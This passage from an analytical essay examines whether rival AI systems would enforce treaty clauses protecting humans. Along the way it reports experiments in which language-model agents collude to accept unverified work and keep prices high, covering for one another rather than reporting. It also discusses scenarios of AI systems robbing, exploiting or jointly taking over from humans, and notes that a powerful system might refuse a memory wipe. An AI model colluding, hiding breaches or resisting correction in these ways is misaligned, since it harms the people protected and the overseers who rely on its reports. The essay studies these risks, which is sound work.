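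| Agents told that the reward had stopped | 56 | 100 | 97 |
| 10-point penalty, unexplained | 66 | 100 | 98 |
| 10-point penalty with a message naming the violation | 19 | 82 | 86 |
| Reward stopped and both memories wiped | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Pairs that had never received a reward did not collude, so the reward started the collusion. Once it had begun, the agents' memory of past rounds was enough to sustain it. GPT-6-Luna colluded less after the reward stopped, but the drop was not consistent from pair to pair, so that model may have been almost as persistent as the others.

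When there was no reward, replacing one agent with a fresh copy ended joint collusion. The fresh copy rejected everything, as the rule required, but its experienced partner still accepted unverified work in 73% of verdicts for GPT-6-Luna, 99% for DeepSeek and 56% for Gemini. If the agents had been trading leniency, the experienced one should have stopped when it got none in return. Cahyono thinks it had instead come to believe that a summary was good enough. Two of the three models accepted work less often when paired with a fresh copy than with their old partner, so the partner's conduct had some influence.

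When the reward continued, newcomers soon joined in the collusion. GPT-6-Luna pairs with one experienced agent colluded twice within five rounds in 15 of 30 runs, compared with 2 of 15 runs for pairs of new agents. Collusion also returned in 69 of 90 runs in which the newcomer was a different model from its partner, so agents evidently do not have to be copies of one another to relax a rule together.

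The forbearance term f is based on the assumption that a signatory keeps quiet because speaking up would hurt its interests. These results suggest that silence could also become a habit. If A stayed quiet about B's early breaches when objecting would have hurt its interests, it might stay quiet even after objecting would do it little harm. Wiping A's memory might help, but a powerful AI system would probably not allow it.

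The agents could not have followed the rule and still approved good work, so relying on a summary was sensible at first. They also rejected almost all the faulty work that Cahyono planted after telling them that full records could now be sent. GPT-6-Luna and DeepSeek accepted it in none of 45 cases each, and Gemini in 2 of 45. If no signatory could fully obey a clause protecting humans, all of them might learn to overlook breaches. That risk would be lower with a clause they could obey and check.

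### Agents that keep prices high

Price collusion between AI agents has a clearer victim, the buyer, who pays more. *Mapping Human Anti-collusion Mechanisms to Multi-agent AI Systems* (Idowu, Almasoud and Alfahid, 2026) describes simulations in which simple learning programs, competing as sellers, settled on prices above the competitive level without communicating or being told to collude.

Agents built on language models also collude, according to the earlier studies that Cahyono reviews. Harmless-looking phrases in their instructions can change how much they collude. In simulations with several products, they divided the market among themselves, which leaves each buyer with less choice. A 2026 experiment by Keppo and colleagues found collusion between language models of different sizes. Adding sellers reduced the collusion, though not steadily.

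Collusion can be hard to tell from weak competition. Cahyono also tried two market games with GPT-6-Luna but abandoned them because even agents with no shared history did not compete at the start. High prices in such a game may mean only that the agents never tried to undercut each other.

These markets resemble Phoebus more than the human clause, because undercutting hurts the other sellers and nobody has promised buyers anything. A more relevant finding comes from one set of simulated markets from 2026, in which instructing agents not to collude was unreliable, but enforcing a rule against it worked. The wording of the human clause may likewise have little effect without enforcement.

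### Agents that report wrongdoing

In other research, by contrast, models sometimes report wrongdoing without being asked. *Whistleblowing and the machine* (Slavkovik, Yu and colleagues, 2026) discusses WhistleBench, a set of tests that measures how likely a language model is to do this. A model counts as attempting to blow the whistle if, for example, it emails a government official, a media contact or an internal authority without the user's approval.

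A model that reports a person or a company has acted for people who could not force it to, and it may have gone against its own user. The benefit it saw in reporting (b) must have outweighed the drawbacks. But reporting another AI system is different. A model that emails a regulator about a fraudulent firm has no partner that could expose the model's own breaches in return, and a test that supplies an email tool makes the report easy to send.

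Slavkovik and colleagues treat reports about users, about the companies that make AI systems and about other AI agents as separate problems. They consider reports about other agents perhaps the hardest to argue for, because it is unclear how much one agent learns about another's behaviour. In the Hugging Face incident, the agents learned a great deal by reading each other's plans on the board, so lack of information does not explain why none of them reported to a human.

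The newcomers in Cahyono's experiment are better evidence that one AI agent will hold another to a rule. With no reward at stake, they rejected their partner's unverified work every time. But judging that work was their assigned job, and they lost nothing by rejecting it. When the reward continued, rejecting good work meant losing points, and the newcomers accepted their partner's work in 40% of verdicts for GPT-6-Luna, 79% for DeepSeek and 49% for Gemini.

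Designers could make reporting misconduct less risky or more rewarding. Idowu and colleagues propose giving immunity to the first agent that reports a collusive arrangement, as competition authorities do with cartels. They also suggest adding agents solely to report the others. Slavkovik and colleagues would add authorised channels, checks on each report and protection against retaliation and false accusations. These are proposals, and they require an institution that the agents cannot overrule.

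AI agents are also harder to punish than firms. Idowu and colleagues note that a developer can copy or slightly alter an agent at almost no cost. If a platform bans one version, the developer can release another with a clean record. In the example pact, B could blame a breach on an old version of itself and claim to have replaced it. A would then struggle to tell whether B's past conduct predicted its future conduct, which weakens one of A's reasons to accuse B.

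### An experiment that would test the claim

None of these agents was in A's position. The agents that attacked Hugging Face were mostly copies of one model with similar tasks. They had signed no pact, and none was a rival with power of its own. The models in the shutdown tests were not competing with the agents they protected, and the paired agents in *Sticky Collusion* were not competing with each other. Real rivals might be more willing to accuse each other, because a penalty for one would help the other.

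A direct test would put models from three developers in charge of separate simulated territories and score each model on the resources it controlled at the end. The models would agree to a pact with a reciprocal clause and a clause that protected an outsider. To make the harm real, the outsider could be a person whose payment depended on whether the models kept their promise.

The experimenters would script one signatory to break the outsider's clause in every round, so every accuser faced the same breach. Another signatory could see the breach and give up 5 points to accuse. A referee would uphold 90% of accusations, and each upheld accusation would prevent five further breaches. The experimenters would vary the spillover loss r, the number of points each breach took from the accuser.

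The enforcement condition predicts when a signatory should accuse at different values of r and b.

| Spillover loss per breach, r | No other reason to enforce (b = 0) | Some concern for the outsider (b = 2) | Strong concern (b = 6) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Silent | Silent | Accuses |
| 1 | Silent | Accuses | Accuses |
| 2 | Accuses | Accuses | Accuses |

The first row matters most because only a signatory with strong concern accuses when it has lost nothing. The experimenters could measure that concern by keeping r at zero and varying how many points a model must give up to accuse. If a model gave up 3 points but not 4, its b would lie between about 3.3 and 4.4. They could also vary the harm to the outsider. A model concerned about the person should give up more points to stop a large loss than a small one, while a model concerned only with seeing rules obeyed might give up the same number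 for both.

Several comparisons would help explain the result. In some runs the accused could accuse its accuser, and in some of those the accuser would have breaches of its own to hide, which would measure f. In other runs the breach would follow the wording of the clause but defeat its purpose. Some groups would consist of copies of one model, to show whether rivals behave differently from copies. Half the runs should give no sign of monitoring, because some models act differently when humans appear to be watching.

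The experiment could be fairly small, since about 60 independent runs per condition would usually be enough to distinguish an accusation rate of 10% from one of 30%. Most of the work would be in making sure that points affect the models' behavior. A model whose behavior didn't depend on its score might accuse freely, which would look like concern for the outsider. The experimenters should therefore first check that models defend their own resources and accuse less often when accusing loses them more points. If the models don't, the experimenters could train them to compete for points, but the training might also reduce any concern for outsiders they had at the start.

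## Would powerful AI systems protect humans for their own reasons?

No one has yet run such an experiment, so there are mainly arguments to go on. The most developed argument for optimism is that rival AI systems would punish B for cheating humans, even if they cared nothing about humans, because they need B to respect the rules that protect the rivals themselves.

### One law for humans and machines

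In *Prefer law to values*, the economist Robin Hanson (2009) compared living among vastly more capable robots to retiring abroad. A retiree has few skills to sell, so he mostly needs his new neighbours to leave his property alone. Whether they share his values matters much less. Hanson thought humans could prosper for a long time if robots "use the same law to keep the peace among themselves" as they use with humans.

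Applied to the example pact, the argument is that A, B and C need rules because each owns things the others could take. If B cheats humans and nobody objects, those rules become less reliable, either because others may copy B or because B has shown that it can't be trusted. A and C therefore punish B to protect themselves.

Hanson said little about why robots would keep humans inside their law. *Might law save us from uncaring AI*, a post on the forum LessWrong, describes law as a promise by a very large group to side with the weak when someone stronger tries to rob them. Anyone who wants to break that promise has to recruit a majority, and each recruit might report the plan. Once a majority has robbed one minority, its members also have to worry about being in the next minority to be robbed, because everyone now knows it can be done.

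Assadi, in *The case for AI property rights*, builds a fuller argument on this fear. He asks why the other 49 American states do not take Alaska's wealth, which he puts at roughly $1 trillion, when they could amend the constitution and would win any war. He thinks the main reason is that people everywhere else would wonder whether they were next, and would stop working and investing. He argues that AI systems that own property would leave humans alone for the same reason, even once human labour is worthless.

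Assadi's historical evidence is weaker than this argument. In *48*, an episode of the podcast AXRP (Filan, 2026), he said that industrial output fell by 80% and the grain harvest by 40% when the Bolsheviks tried to abolish private property after 1917. But Russia was also fighting a civil war. And the Bolsheviks threatened nearly every owner, whereas robbing one clearly marked group may not frighten everybody else. Courts in the American South reliably protected property among white people for generations, while the law denied enslaved people nearly all rights.

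The LessWrong post concedes that if there is a clear line between humans and AI systems, the systems can rob humans and stop there, so no system need fear being robbed next. The post therefore expresses hope for many kinds of robots and human–robot mixtures, all under the same laws, so that there is no obvious line.

### Which signatories would fear being next

The fear of being next enters the enforcement condition through r, the spillover loss. Suppose A would lose 100 units if the others stopped protecting its property. If b stays at 2, A accuses B of a letter breach when each unpunished breach raises the chance of that loss by more than about 0.7 percentage points, and of a spirit breach when it raises the chance by more than about 2.1 points. A signatory with a lot to lose would therefore make the accusation even if each unpunished breach raised its own risk only slightly.

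Assadi expects the weaker AI systems to feel this fear most, because better systems will eventually replace them and they will then be like humans, owning property without doing useful work. Filan asked about systems so capable that nothing would ever replace them. Assadi replied that these systems would still need the weaker systems' labour, and that the weaker systems might refuse to work for the same wages. Filan suggested that the strongest systems could seize the weaker systems' computers and run copies of themselves on them. Assadi thought the weaker systems could destroy the computers first.

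The argument therefore depends on how power is divided. If A, B and C are equally strong, each is safe mainly because it can retaliate, so it can learn little about its own future from a precedent about defenceless humans. If A is much weaker than B, it has more to fear, but it would also find it harder to impose a sanction on B, which raises k. The signatories with the largest r may therefore be those least able to act on it. The argument is strongest when B depends on many weak systems that can act together.

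Filan also objected that humans kill pigs without worrying that AI systems will follow their example. Assadi answered that pigs do not follow a rule against killing, and that most people have never expected more capable beings to come after them, whereas AI systems will expect this. The second answer is only partly convincing, because people who work on AI risk do expect such beings, and Filan's impression was that they are vegetarian more often than others but mostly still eat meat.

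A precedent can also work against humans. Filan imagined that each AI system has a 0.5% chance of robbing humans, and that once one has done so, the rest have less reason not to. If these chances are independent, the chance that at least one system robs humans is about 1.5% with three systems and 39% with a hundred. Assadi found this somewhat concerning and suggested that the systems might police each other, though this assumes they would have a reason to.

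### What cheating humans reveals about a signatory

If system B breaches a clause that protects humans, the precedent changes what other systems may do. System A also learns something about B from the breach, although the hen comparison in the supplement to *If Anyone Builds It* implies that A learns very little.

Yudkowsky and Soares expect an AI system to keep its deals with those who can tell a reliable partner from an unreliable one. They compare it to a used-car salesman who is honest with mechanics, because they can tell whether a car works, but dishonest with anyone who looks gullible. Humans can't read an AI system's mind well enough to know whether it is reliable, so it could cheat them while dealing honestly with its equals.

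How much A learns depends on how many systems would behave like the salesman. In the invented figures below, 90% of the systems that would cheat A also cheat humans.

| Chance that B would cheat A, before the breach | Share of systems honest with A that still cheat humans | Chance that B would cheat A, after the breach |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10% | 50% |
| 10% | 80% | 11% |
| 0.1%, because A has inspected B | 10% | 0.9% |

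The breach is a serious warning to A in the first row, where few honest partners cheat humans, but A learns almost nothing from it in the second, where most do. The first row is more plausible than the hen comparison suggests, because B made a written promise to A.

But even a serious warning may not lead A to accuse B. A can respond by demanding more security before it trades with B, without losing the 5 units that an accusation would cost it. Humans might still be protected without an accusation, because B may keep the human clause to avoid losing its partners' trust.

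Both sides cite broken treaties with Native Americans. Yudkowsky and Soares note that Europeans broke some of these treaties once the tribes could no longer resist. Assadi thinks President Andrew Jackson's removal of the Cherokees was a mistake even on selfish grounds, because other tribes stopped trusting American offers and later wars became worse. But those tribes were in the same position as the Cherokees. Assadi does not claim that the United States also lost the trust of Britain or France, whose position was closer to A's. People in C's territory might trust B less after it cheated its own towns, but B may not need their trust.

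### Inspection between AI systems

The last row of the table shows why it matters whether AI systems can inspect each other's minds. Yudkowsky and Soares suggest that if such inspection proves difficult, the systems could redesign themselves to be easier to check, or jointly build another system they all trust.

They support this with a 2014 result from their own institute, MIRI. MIRI's researchers wrote a program called FairBot to play the prisoner's dilemma. It reads its opponent's code and cooperates only if it can prove that the opponent will cooperate too. The researchers proved that two FairBots always cooperate, even if they are written in different programming languages.

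Assadi doubts that this carries over to the systems people build. He argues that a neural network is opaque even to itself, so sharing its code or weights would not fully reveal what it will do. A jointly built enforcer could contain a back door that a weaker party fails to spot. The FairBot result is a proof about programs designed to reason about each other's code. It shows that such trust is possible in principle, but not that large neural networks could achieve it. Finding out whether rivals can reliably predict each other by inspection would probably do the most to settle the argument from reputation.

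Inspection would also raise q, the chance that an accusation succeeds, particularly for a spirit breach, because A might be able to find B's purpose by inspecting B's mind. This would help humans only if A already had some reason to accuse B. An enforcer built jointly by A, B and C could help more, because it would not need such a reason if they had told it to enforce the whole pact. But A, B and C would choose its instructions, and each might prefer to leave out the clause that protects humans.

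### Why the wording of the pact matters

Signatories have more to fear from a precedent when the same clause protects both them and humans. Suppose one clause forbids signatories to divert electricity from any owner, human or AI. If A accepts B's excuse for taking electricity from human towns, B may use the same excuse to take A's. If a separate clause protects humans, A can let it lapse while the clause protecting A stays in force. Putting both clauses in one treaty helps somewhat, because openly abandoning part of a treaty casts doubt on the rest.

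The guarantors of the League of Nations' minority treaties did roughly this. They criticised Poland for renouncing its obligations but seldom for mistreating a minority. B would therefore do better to evade the human clause quietly than to renounce it.

A breach of the treaty's spirit but not its letter makes this easy, because the partners can agree that it was lawful. Suppose B taxes all electricity at a rate its computing centres can easily pay but the towns can't. A and C can say B has stolen nothing and the pact remains in force. This sets no precedent for theft, so Assadi's fear adds almost nothing to r.

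Signatories would have more reason to object if they relied on the pact's purpose themselves. If B bought up the power supply of A's computing centres instead of seizing the computers, A might want an arbitrator to look beyond the pact's wording. If the arbitrator had to read every clause in light of its purpose, A would have a stake in how it read the clause protecting humans.

### What trade with humans would add

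In *AI Rights for Human Safety*, Salib and Goldstein argue that trade could give AI systems a different reason for restraint. If AI systems can own property and enforce contracts, they and humans can make many small exchanges, such as computing power for a new medicine. Each exchange benefits both sides a little, and over time the gains from continued trade exceed what either side could get by destroying the other. Salib and Goldstein do not think a contract not to destroy each other would work, because the destroyed side could not sue.

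Human labour could have value even if AI systems were better at every task, but not necessarily enough to keep humans safe. Suppose B can use an hour of computing either to check ten machines or to do research worth 500 units. Each check then uses computing that could have produced research worth 50 units, so B could give a person who checks one machine an hour up to 50 units for that work without being worse off. But if B could get 60 units an hour from the land and electricity that support the person, it would gain more by taking them.

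Whether A loses anything when B harms people in B's territory depends on whether A buys from them. If B's power cuts stop a workshop that supplies A, A has a spillover loss. If the workshop supplies only B, A loses nothing, although B has its own reason to keep the power on. In both cases, trade protects people who produce something and does much less for children or the sick. Assadi's argument does not have this weakness, because under it humans can live entirely off what they own.

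### Cooperation without a state

In *Some economics of artificial super intelligence*, Thompson (2025) asks how a very powerful AI system would treat humans if no government could punish it. Economists have found many communities that kept agreements without a state, and Thompson applies similar reasoning to AI.

In one version of his model, people can move from one AI system's territory to another's. Suppose B could take 100 units from its people this year, after which so many would leave that it could take only 20 a year. It could also take 60 every year without driving them out. B does better with the moderate amount if

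δ(100 − 20) ≥ 100 − 60

where δ is the value B puts on a unit next year compared with a unit now. B therefore holds back if δ is at least 0.5. Thompson expects AI systems to be patient, because they can back themselves up and have no natural lifespan.

If productive people flee from B to A's territory, A gains from B's cheating, so r is negative and A has even less reason to accuse B. B may still treat people better to avoid losing them. If the refugees produce little, A has to support them, so r is positive, as it was for Bangladesh when it sheltered the Rohingya. But A could avoid that loss by closing its border.

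The AI systems could also agree not to take in each other's people. Thompson accepts that humans could then no longer threaten to leave, but he argues that a patient system would still limit how much it takes, because people who lose everything produce less. Even a system with only one chance to take from humans might pay them in advance, since it can't steal goods that nobody has made yet. He says the worst outcome occurs only if humans can't punish the system, can't leave, and the system cares little about the future.

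The model is about avoiding catastrophe, a lower standard than the human clause sets. A system that takes 60 units a year from its people may be breaking its promise to let them live well. The protection also depends on humans producing something the system wants. If B wants only the humans' land and electricity, they can't restrain it by threatening to stop work.

### A signatory that cares about humans

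One signatory with a large b could accuse B even if it suffered no spillover loss. Assadi told Filan that Anthropic's model Claude already loves humans in something like the way people love dogs. Filan replied that this is little evidence about Grok or Gemini. Assadi himself expects AI systems' values to drift. Yudkowsky and Soares accept that weaker AI systems trained to talk like honourable people may keep their promises, but they expect this to fail as the systems become far more capable. They add that an early version's promise might not bind its successor.

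Suppose A's concern does survive and makes b equal to 12 for a letter breach. Accusing B has an expected gain of 10.8 for A and a loss of 5, which leaves A 5.8 ahead. Suppose also that each breach is worth 3 units to B. The accusation has a 90% chance of preventing five breaches, so B expects to lose 13.5 units from it. If B offers A 10 units to keep quiet, both do better by making the deal. With these numbers, A would accuse B if b were above about 5.6 and B made no offer. But b would have to be above about 20.6 for A to refuse every offer that leaves B better off than being accused.

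Thane Ruthenis describes a similar temptation in *A Common-Sense Case For Mutually-Misaligned AGIs Allying Against Humans*, in which humans might offer an AI small rewards, while a fellow AI might give it another star system for covering up some misconduct. An AI with mild concern for humans and large ambitions elsewhere would often take the larger offer.

But A could take B's payment for its silence and ask for more next month. If several signatories cared as much as A does, B would have to pay each of them, since any of them could accuse B. B could afford to pay two, who would accept a total of just over 11.6 units, but not three, who would want more than 17.4. A might also ask for its payment in electricity for the towns, so that B delivered 85 units instead of 60. The towns would still get less than the pact promised, but more than if A had said nothing.

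A signatory that cared about humans might also arouse suspicion, as kin-states did, especially if it wanted B's territory. It would have to care about humans in general, because if A cared only about the people it governed, b would be zero for a breach in B's towns.

### Would AI systems join forces against humans?

Ruthenis thinks rival AI systems would side with each other against humans even if they had no loyalty to one another. Other writers have suggested that very capable systems would reason alike and so predict each other, or that they would build a successor to serve all their goals. Ruthenis finds these ideas plausible but unnecessary, because he thinks it is enough that powerful parties can talk to each other faster and more often than to the weak.

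He imagines a tribe facing two colonial powers that hate each other. The tribe offers to help one of them in return for protection. But the two powers meet each other far more often than either meets the tribe, and they bargain over many other things. One of them hints at the tribe's offer to win a point in another negotiation, the other makes a better offer, and eventually they agree to exploit the tribe together. In the enforcement condition, this mainly concerns f, because a signatory that accuses B over humans would endanger all its other business with B. B could also outbid anything humans could add to b.

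A commenter on Ruthenis's essay replied that colonial powers mostly fought each other, and that different tribes allied with different powers. The commenter also expected AI systems that partly share human values to form a natural alliance around humans, and the others to form a rival group. Ruthenis asked how often the colonised came out ahead. The commenter conceded that they generally did not, but said that some tribes did much better than others, partly because of the allies they chose. Rivalry between powerful AI systems may therefore let humans choose a protector without ensuring that any of them would protect humans well.

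Assadi doubts that varied AI systems could act together so smoothly. Even perfectly rational parties may fail to agree, because each hides what it can do and none can fully commit to keeping a deal. These problems should be worse among systems with different designs and abilities. But the example pact has three signatories, and *Might law save us from uncaring AI* points out that three agents with half the world's power could organise a takeover more easily than millions could.

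The difficulty of colluding also protects humans from some dangers more than others. A plan to seize all human property might need several systems to act at once, and one of them could reveal it or demand a larger share. But B can withhold the towns' electricity without help, and A and C can stay silent about it without trusting B, sharing its goals or agreeing on anything with it.
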